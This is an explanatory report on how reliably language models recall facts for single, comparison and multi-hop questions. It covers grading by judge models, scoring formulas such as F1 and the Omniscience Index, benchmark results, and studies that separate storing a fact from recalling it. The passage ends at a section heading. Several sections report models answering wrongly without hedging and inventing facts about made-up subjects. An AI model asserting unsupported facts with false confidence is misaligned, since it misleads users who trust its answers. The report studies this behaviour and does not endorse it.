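# How reliably language models recall facts for comparison and multi-hop questions, and when external evidence corrects them

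## What it means for a model to answer from memory

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on enormous collections of writing teaches it grammar and also facts, such as capital cities, dates of death and the venue where a band first played. It can therefore answer a factual question without consulting any source. Researchers call the facts it holds in this way its parametric knowledge, after its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Answering from the weights alone, with no documents, search or other tools, is called closed-book question answering. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave the task that name and compared it to an exam taken without the textbook.

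### How facts end up in the weights

A language model is trained by guessing the next word in a text, an enormous number of times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the blank more or less at random. Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word in the actual text more likely. After millions of sentences, the model favours "right" or "around".

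A model learns language and facts together by predicting words in its training text. Suppose that text includes a sentence about the English rock band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Grammar does little to predict the word "Boardwalk", so the weights have to change to link the band, the first gig and the club. Roberts and colleagues studied T5, a Google model that learns by restoring words deleted from a passage. They illustrate the method with a sentence about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. They then trained T5 further on questions and answers and tested it by giving it only the question.

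A database stores a fact in a known place, where a program can read it and an editor can correct it, but a model's weights have no entry for Oasis. Roberts and colleagues point out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact, and that there is no direct way to update or remove one afterwards. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases" in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), a statement addressed to creators and publishers worried about copying. In it, the company concedes that a model occasionally repeats a passage, usually one that appears on many websites. The contrast still holds in the ordinary case, where a closed-book answer is newly generated text.

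The facts a model recalls come from its training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama scored 40.3% on a closed-book test of factual knowledge after ordinary training, and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

To answer a question, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

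Unless training has taught it to decline, a model that lacks a fact still generates an answer, and the most likely words are those that would suit a true answer. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described such systems as "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why more training does not eliminate errors for every kind of content. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. Pets' birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that saw a date once or never cannot work it out from other birthdays. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

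### One lookup, two side by side, two in a row

Factual questions differ in how many facts they need and how those facts fit together. It helps to count lookups, where a lookup means retrieving one fact from the model's weights or from a document.

Answering "Where did Oasis play their first show?" requires one fact, that they played it at the Boardwalk in August 1991. A wrong answer could look just as plausible. King Tut's Wah Wah Hut in Glasgow, for example, is a real club where the head of Creation Records discovered the band in 1993. A model can also have a fact stored and still fail to produce it when the question asks for it in an unfamiliar way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what a model has stored from what it can recall.

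"Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" is a comparison question. To answer it, a model has to find the same attribute of two things and then choose between them. The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long and the Rhine about 1,230, so the answer is the Danube. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model could do them in either order or at once. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) gives an example that compares dates, working out whether the English poet Robert Graves or the Italian writer Dino Buzzati died first by finding the year each man died (1985 and 1972) and taking the earlier.

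The river question comes from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which uses comparisons partly because most of them do not appear in any text. The web holds the length of nearly every large river, but few pages compare any particular two. A model that answers such a question correctly has therefore probably either compared the two lengths or relied on a cue that happened to give the right answer, such as which river is more famous, rather than memorised the comparison.

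"What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" is a multi-hop question because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call the unstated middle result, here the number 86, the bridge entity. The example follows one in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which also tests questions that look similar but have a different structure. To add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died, a model also needs two facts, but it can recall them independently, as with the rivers, and then add them.

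How much a factual error affects the answer depends on the structure of the question. A model can misremember the Danube's length by a thousand kilometres and still correctly answer that it is longer than the Rhine. But if the question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died, an error of one year gives the wrong element. This mistake is easy to make because Tesla was born in 1856 and died in 1943, and subtracting the years gives 87, the atomic number of francium. He was actually 86, the atomic number of radon, because he died in January and his birthday was in July.

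Suppose a model answers 90% of single-fact questions correctly and its errors are independent. A two-hop question requires two facts, so the model gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, right, since a blind guess among 118 elements adds almost nothing. On comparisons, the model also has both facts 81% of the time, but it can guess on the rest and get half of them right, for a total of 90.5%. A high comparison score is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, and real models may not use even the facts they have.

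### Answering at once and writing out the steps

One way for a model to answer the Tesla question is to give the element straight away, so that the first word of its reply is "radon". Before producing that word, the network has to find Tesla's age internally and use it to find the element. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

The model can also write out the intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. For the Tesla question, it writes that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon, and then the answer. This helps because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once it has written "86", it no longer has to carry the number internally and only has to answer a question about a single fact. For the rivers, the model writes down both lengths and then compares the two figures in its input.

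A user can ask a model for written reasoning by telling it to work step by step, and many recent models write out their reasoning before replying without being asked. Calderon and colleagues call both "thinking", and this report uses that term interchangeably with "written reasoning". Researchers studying latent reasoning, which happens without written steps, have to prevent written reasoning. Greenblatt required an immediate answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) goes further by teaching models invented facts, so that they cannot have memorized the answer to a question that combines two of them.

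Thinking takes time and computation because the model has to generate more words. A model that writes a page of reasoning without documents or search is still answering closed-book, and its reasoning can only be as good as the facts it recalls. If it wrongly recalls that Tesla died at 87, the next step leads to francium, element 87, even though the argument may look sound.

### What retrieval adds

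Retrieval adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. Before the model answers, a system fetches documents or database entries that seem relevant and places them alongside the question. Companies usually call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Roberts and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam, in which the student still has to find the right page. Reading comprehension is easier because the model is given the passage that contains the answer.

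One good passage is enough for the Oasis question. Given a biography of the band that names the Boardwalk, the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. The river question needs a source for each river, or one table that lists both. The Tesla question is difficult for the search as well as for the model. A search on the whole question will probably return pages about Tesla and few about radon, because nothing in the wording points to radon. A system may have to search, find the age in the results, and search again.

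Training a model on a fact evidently does not guarantee that the model can recall it, so supplying the text can still help. In *NanoKnow* (2026), models of several sizes all answered far more accurately when given a passage from their own training data that contained the answer.

A model given a passage can draw on both its weights and the text, and the two can disagree. Suppose a question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and the system retrieves a page that miscalculates his age as 87. A model that would have correctly answered radon (86) from memory may now answer francium (87). Retrieval can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one, depending largely on what the model would have answered without it. Closed-book accuracy therefore matters even for systems that can search. Searching also takes time and money, which is a reason to skip it when memory is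 enough.

### Why a guess looks like a fact

Models mostly do not mark their guesses, so a user cannot reliably tell from the wording which answers to check. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models factual questions, some with a key detail removed, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Asking a model how sure it is offers limited help, because self-reported confidence does not reliably separate correct answers from made-up ones, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

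People generally overestimate how accurate model answers are, according to a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and described by UC Irvine (2025). Having an AI answer may also make people less inclined to doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people on questions chosen because the AI's advice was wrong. Those with access to the advice almost stopped suspending judgment and grew much more confident. Because the questions were chosen this way, the study cannot show how often ordinary AI advice is wrong.

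How often a model's memory is wrong depends on the question. This report covers how reliably models recall single facts and how much worse they do on an obscure band than on Oasis. It also covers whether a model comparing two rivers uses the lengths it has stored, and whether it can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. Any figure depends on who or what graded the answers, and on whether it measures accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) or precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly). The report also examines when a retrieved passage corrects a wrong answer, when it makes a right answer wrong, and how a system can tell, before it replies, whether to rely on its memory or the passage.

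## How answers are graded by another model

A closed-book recall test can have thousands of questions, so comparing twenty models means grading tens of thousands of answers. Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge model, compare each answer with a reference answer and assign a label. A program then calculates a score from the label counts. This method is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). A published score therefore depends on what the tested model knows, how the researchers worded the questions, which answers the judge accepted and which formula the researchers chose.

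### From a question to a label

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Each question has one indisputable answer, and the question writers deliberately collected ones that GPT-4 got wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's cleaned version of 1,000 questions and prints its whole grading prompt, in which the main example is the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?"

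The tested model answers closed-book, receiving only the question. The judge receives the question, the reference answer ("Malia and Sasha"), the tested model's reply and a grading prompt of about 1,100 words with examples and rules. It labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Older tests used a program that checked whether the reply matched the reference exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. Exact matching almost never credits a wrong answer, but it misses most right ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that it caught only 19% to 40% of the correct answers to questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, depending on the kind of question, because the models phrased the rest differently from the reference. A reply that names the Obama daughters as "Malia Ann and Natasha Marian" would fail an exact match,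 although Google's prompt lists it as a correct answer. A looser program that only looks for both names would wrongly accept "Malia, Sasha, and Susan".

Many of the rules deal with hedging. A reply that correctly names Obama's daughters and adds "but I'm not sure" is correct. A reply that his child may be named James is incorrect, because it still gives a wrong answer. A reply that offers three possible pairs of names and chooses none counts as not attempted, so listing guesses earns no credit.

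Numerical answers need their own grading rules. The original SimpleQA prompt required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure. A model that answered 8,333 when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 was marked wrong because the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question. Small counts had to match exactly, but most mid-sized quantities could differ by about 1% either way and very large ones by about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, rewriting the references to include these ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

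Some tests add a fourth label, "partially correct". One is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a question about the heat content of coal coke with the reference answer 24.8. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. The line between correct and partially correct is hard to draw consistently. Their grading prompt counts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28.

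### From labels to a score

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partial, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, so the total number of questions is *N* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. SimpleQA has no partial label, so *p* is zero there. Accuracy is *c* / *N*. Precision, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", is *c* / (*c* + *i*).

Both SimpleQA papers combine these two figures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

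F1 = 2 × accuracy × precision / (accuracy + precision)

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. Substituting the definitions simplifies the formula to F1 = 2*c* / (*N* + number attempted).

Artificial Analysis reports two measures besides accuracy. Its hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Its net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*. The index runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels one right answer.

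Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A attempts all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| F1 | 60 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 |

The two models have equal F1 scores, but which one is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *x*, model A scores 60 − 40*x* and model B scores 45 − 5*x*, so B scores higher when *x* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who can easily check answers may prefer A, while a nurse looking up a dose would prefer B.

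The formulas also reward guessing to different degrees. A guess can never lower accuracy. It raises F1 on average when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, which is 30% for both models here. It raises the net score on average only when it is more likely right than wrong. If model B guessed on ten more questions and got three right, its F1 would stay at 60, while its net score would fall from 40 to 36.

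This matters beyond the leaderboards if developers train models to do well on them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the dominant benchmarks should change their scoring because it penalises models for expressing uncertainty. The net score removes that penalty, but it can rank a model highly for answering nothing. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their 2025 test. The most cautious of those models declined 58% of the questions. As a possible remedy, they suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that attempted everything and got half right would then score 25, while one that declined everything would still score 0.

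### Precision of answers, of stated facts and of the judge

Papers in this area define "precision" differently. In SimpleQA, it is the share of a model's attempted answers that are correct. The model chooses which questions to attempt, so high precision can reflect either broad knowledge or just caution.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, apply this kind of grading to lists of facts. They argue that fixed questions test only what a benchmark's designers thought to ask, so they instead prompt a model to state everything it knows about a subject. Their subjects come from 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Each fact is a short statement, such as that the cinematographer Robbie Ryan was born in 1970. Precision is the share of the model's statements that Wikipedia and a collection of web pages support. Recall here is the share of facts in the reference collection that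 the model's list covers.

Giordano and Razniewski found that high precision went with low recall across 20 models. GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, had a precision of 92.8% but covered only 8.9% of the reference facts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1, with 64.0% precision and 34.9% recall, and no model covered more than 35%. They also asked three models about 100 invented subjects, such as the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts". The correct response was an empty list, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout stated facts for 91 of the subjects and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so for 22.

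Precision here understates how many statements are true. The judge found that the passages it saw contradicted 11.5% of the statements and did not settle another 24.2%. Both groups count against the model being graded, though some of the unsettled statements are surely true. In a check on 100 subjects, a collection of 20 web pages held only 41% of the information in a collection of 200.

The judge's precision is the share of its "correct" labels that a human marker would confirm, and its recall is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts. Gekhman and colleagues estimated their judge's precision at 91% to 100%, depending on the kind of question, and its recall at close to 100%. The judge's precision is separate from the tested model's, so either can be high while the other is low.

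### How researchers check the judge

Researchers can check a model's grading by having another model grade the same answers. Calderon and colleagues did this in their study of stored and recalled facts, comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 4,160 responses. The two agreed on 98.2%. Most of the disagreements involved labels such as "partially correct", which the researchers left out of their analysis. When they read examples of the disagreements, they usually sided with Gemini, as expected, because they had tuned the prompt for it. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on the choice of judge, but both judges could still make the same errors, for instance when the reference answer is wrong.

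Comparing a model's grades with people's gives stronger evidence of its accuracy. *Inside-Out* used Qwen2.5 14B to judge answers from smaller models of other families. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample of a thousand would have included only about 16 right answers. Gekhman and colleagues instead graded 540 answers the judge had accepted and 540 it had rejected, leaving out exact matches. For questions about spouses, they agreed with the judge on 129 of the 135 accepted answers and all 135 rejected ones.

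Weighted by how common each group was in the full data, these results give a judge accuracy of 99.96% for spouses. That figure means little because nearly every answer is wrong, so a judge that rejected almost everything would almost always be right. Exact matching scores 99.12% even though it misses four in five correct answers here. The judge's precision on these questions, 96.4%, is more informative.

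The results hold up on a more balanced sample. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short answers, half of which the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had labelled correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 between the judge and one person, 0.93 between the judge and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. The judge also showed no bias towards its own model family, since its agreement with the first person was 0.97 on Gemini's answers and 0.98 on those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

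*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but the model agreed with a human annotator less often, on 92.0% of short answers. Judge quality evidently varies with the questions and the prompt, so an agreement rate from one benchmark does not carry over to another.

Giordano and Razniewski tested their judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, on statements they already knew to be true or false. It accepted 91.5% of 7,479 facts taken from Wikipedia and submitted as if a model had stated them. It also accepted 2.2% of 3,065 false statements, which they made by swapping in an answer that belonged to another subject. A model that stated only true facts from Wikipedia would therefore score about 91.5% for precision, so GPT-5 Nano's 92.8% may be about as high as the method allows. The judge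 accepted only 56.2% of facts drawn from web pages, partly because the search step failed to find the right passage and partly because the extracted facts were themselves poor. In a check of 200 statements, the judge and a human marker agreed on 80%.

### How judge errors move a score

The effect of these errors on a score follows from two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly accepts. Then:

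observed accuracy = true accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares marks from people and a judge model on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Both marked 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect. The judge rejected 10.8% that people had accepted and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Accuracy was therefore 72.0% by the human marks but 62.1% by the judge's. Measured against the human marks, the judge's true-positive rate was 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%, and its false-positive rate was 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%. Many of its mistakes were on answers that were factually consistent with the reference but less specific.

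If the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates are known, the true accuracy can be calculated by subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed accuracy, then dividing by the difference between the two rates. Here that is (62.1 − 3.2) / (85 − 3.2), or 72%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Judge errors also shrink the measured gap between models. With the same judge, a second model with a true accuracy of 62% would score about 54%, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 8. The correction and the ranking both depend on the judge making errors at the same rates for every model. A strict judge may penalise a model that writes terse answers more than one that writes full sentences.

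A lenient judge can shrink the gaps between systems much further. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, took 500 stored answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had graded and regraded them with two other judges, using the same prompt. GPT-5 changed 129 verdicts in the tested system's favour and 20 against it, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini changed 195 in its favour and 16 against. On one measure, the leading system's margin over its nearest rival fell from 33.3 points under the original judge to 4.1 under GPT-4.1-mini, though the nearest rival was a different system under each judge.

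### Judging without a short reference answer

Most of the good results above concern answers a few words long, and grading these is a different task from grading an argument. To compare a reply with "Malia and Sasha", for example, a judge needs to do little more than recognise the same names.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. One part of the exam requires candidates to write a legal judgment. The examining committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, all below the pass mark of 50. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave the same texts 88, 90 and 85. It gave each text 28 points out of 30 for use of legal provisions, while the committee gave them all 0. Scores for language were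 much closer: GPT-4o gave each text 8 out of 10, and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

No correction formula can fix this, because the judge hardly distinguished the best text from the worst. The committee remarked that some of the writing looked professional until one read it carefully, and GPT-4o apparently rewarded that appearance. However, the test used only three texts and one judge, which is now well behind the best models. Newer judges do better in some settings. In *GradeLegal* (2026), which covers German legal cases, the best agreement between GPT-5.2 and human graders was 0.873, compared with 0.911 between the two human graders who agreed most. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human graders stayed close to zero.

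Breaking grading into small checks also helps. *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work such as reading architectural drawings, has the judge decide pass or fail on one criterion at a time. Each criterion works much like a short reference answer. The judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of these decisions, and the human raters agreed with each other on 99.8%.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, on individual sentences taken from longer text. The judges agreed on 83% to 85% of the sentences written by two OpenAI models. For one of those models, Gemini marked 50.0% of the sampled sentences correct and GPT-4o marked 39.7%. A ten-point difference between two models' long-form scores could therefore come from the choice of judge alone.

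### How the question prompt changes the score

When a user asks only the question, the model decides whether to guess, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it runs the test of that name, reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18% for accuracy, however much it knew.

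On August 27, 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction to each question, after trying nine wordings on 12 models. The instruction opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. Among the models Epoch reran, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired its earlier scores, so those published before that date do not belong in the same ranking as later ones.

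When a model declines almost no questions, its accuracy, precision and F1 are nearly equal, which avoids the puzzle of models A and B. But the test then no longer measures whether the model can tell when it does not know. Epoch's figure is best read as an estimate of how much a model can recall when pushed to answer. Google's F1 comes without that push and is best read as a mixture of recall and caution.

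Artificial Analysis, by contrast, tells the tested model to be clear when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". For this reason, scores from the two benchmarks would differ even if the questions were equally hard.

Asking for several facts at once also lowers the score. In a test by ul Islam and colleagues, 16 small open models answered 3,000 questions, each asked alone and as one of five parts of a longer request. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. Within the longer requests, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. A benchmark of single questions may overstate how accurate a model will be when a user asks it for a biography.

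### The scores in December 2026

Google and Epoch score SimpleQA Verified differently. Google's official leaderboard uses F1, while Epoch tells models to guess and reports plain accuracy. The 2025 results from Haas and colleagues best show how much this choice matters, because they include each component of the score. The models they tested are now old, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6.

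| Model (2025) | Attempted | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 |

Claude Opus 4 was far behind GPT-4o in accuracy but slightly ahead of GPT-5 in precision, at 54.1% to 53.8%. It attempted only about a third of the questions, presumably the ones it was surest of, so its precision comes from an easier selection than GPT-5's. Neither its accuracy nor its precision shows how it would have done if it had answered every question.

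These scores don't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use, because SimpleQA's writers sought questions that GPT-4 failed, and Haas and colleagues then favoured questions that three later models got wrong. Haas and colleagues also removed repetitive questions, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They corrected or dropped questions with doubtful reference answers, since a judge will mark a true answer wrong if the reference is wrong. Scores can also rise if the questions leak into training data, which Epoch suspects happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. The test doesn't measure recall once a model can search, because models with tools scored almost perfectly.

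Scores on AA-Omniscience have changed faster. In the 2025 paper, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. But its hallucination rate of 81% implies that about 49% of its answers were wrong, for a net score of about −10. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

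Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore roughly 57%. Its precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, was still about 87% because it got so many questions right. The hallucination rate alone would make the model look unreliable, and the accuracy alone would hide that when it does not know an answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of saying so.

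Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon is also at 4%. This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that puts its accuracy at about 66% or less, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2's. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may still be better off with Carbon.

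## Recalling single facts, common and rare

Language models answer questions about famous things more accurately than questions about obscure ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that found this. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showed that accuracy rose strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. Results on PopQA, a test from the same year, also linked accuracy to popularity. Researchers usually took such results to mean that models had no room for rare facts and so never stored them.

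The remedy depends on why the model fails to recall a fact. A model that lacks the fact needs more capacity or more training text. If the fact is in the weights but the model cannot produce it when asked, extra size may help little, and a different prompt or more thinking may help more.

### Why a model might run out of room

Founding years, like the pets' birthdays mentioned earlier, follow no pattern, so a model has to use part of its capacity to store each one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (2026)* estimates that a single year takes about nine bits, the equivalent of nine yes-or-no answers. This assumes the model knows roughly what kind of organisation it is and can limit the date to between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possible years. The paper therefore expects the number of such facts a model holds to grow with its number of parameters.

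Smith and colleagues measured the combined effect of size and rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and scored its title, authors, year and other details. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this curve:

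quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the curve arises because a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. On this account, a rare fact may leave a trace in the weights that is too faint to use. Scoring only the finished references cannot distinguish such a trace from no trace.

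### The same question about a famous and an obscure thing

Obscure subjects might also attract harder questions. For example, a quiz might ask where a famous university is, while asking who designed the library of a minor one. In *ComparisonQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking the same question about two entities of the same type, one common and one rare. They drew the entities from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and ranked them by how many relationships it lists for each. A language model wrote a question that suited both entities, with four answer options. The benchmark has 283,455 pairs. Three postgraduate students checked 200 of them and judged 95.5% sound for both entities.

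All 16 models were less accurate on the rare entity. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.8%, so its share of wrong answers more than doubled. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model given a few worked examples first, fell from 75.6% to 61.0%.

Multiple-choice tests overstate recall when a model can eliminate options, and blind guessing alone scores 25%. Zong and colleagues therefore ran a second round, in which a correct choice counted only if the model also showed low uncertainty about the right answer without seeing the options. With this scoring, Llama 3 8B's gap between common and rare entities grew from 14.6 to 21.5 points.

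Each question in ComparisonQA concerns one entity, and the comparison is between the model's scores on the two versions. Despite its name, the dataset contains no comparison questions like the one about the Danube and the Rhine. The design shows that rarity itself lowers accuracy, but a wrong answer does not indicate whether the model had stored the fact.

### Testing storage and recall separately

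Calderon and colleagues designed a benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate the two. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a band formed in Glasgow in 1985. According to its Wikipedia page, three former members of the band Friends Again founded it along with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. One gives the model the opening of the page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has it continue the text. The other gives the same opening and then asks for the bassist's name. Both recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in its training data.

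Four more questions test recall without the page. Two ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to the page and the other as a person might say it. The other two reverse the question, asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade, *g*, is the precision of its eight answers.

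A model counts as encoding a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, and as knowing it if *g* is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without thinking, but storage only without it, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored. Testing 13 models produced about 4.5 million answers.

Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the combined results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

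| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
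| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest models of their families in the test, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. By this measure of encoding, nearly nine in ten of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not recall with or without thinking were in its weights.

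Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, whether or not it saw the page, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. In practice, answers about one fact tend to succeed or fail together, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5's results give an idea of its size. Under the full definition, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 83% when only the two forward questions counted. The remaining gap of 17 points is about half the original.

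Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smallest model had stored so little that there were few facts it could fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 27 billion. Larger models in this family were better at both storage and recall, but recall still lagged behind.

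### Popular and rare pages

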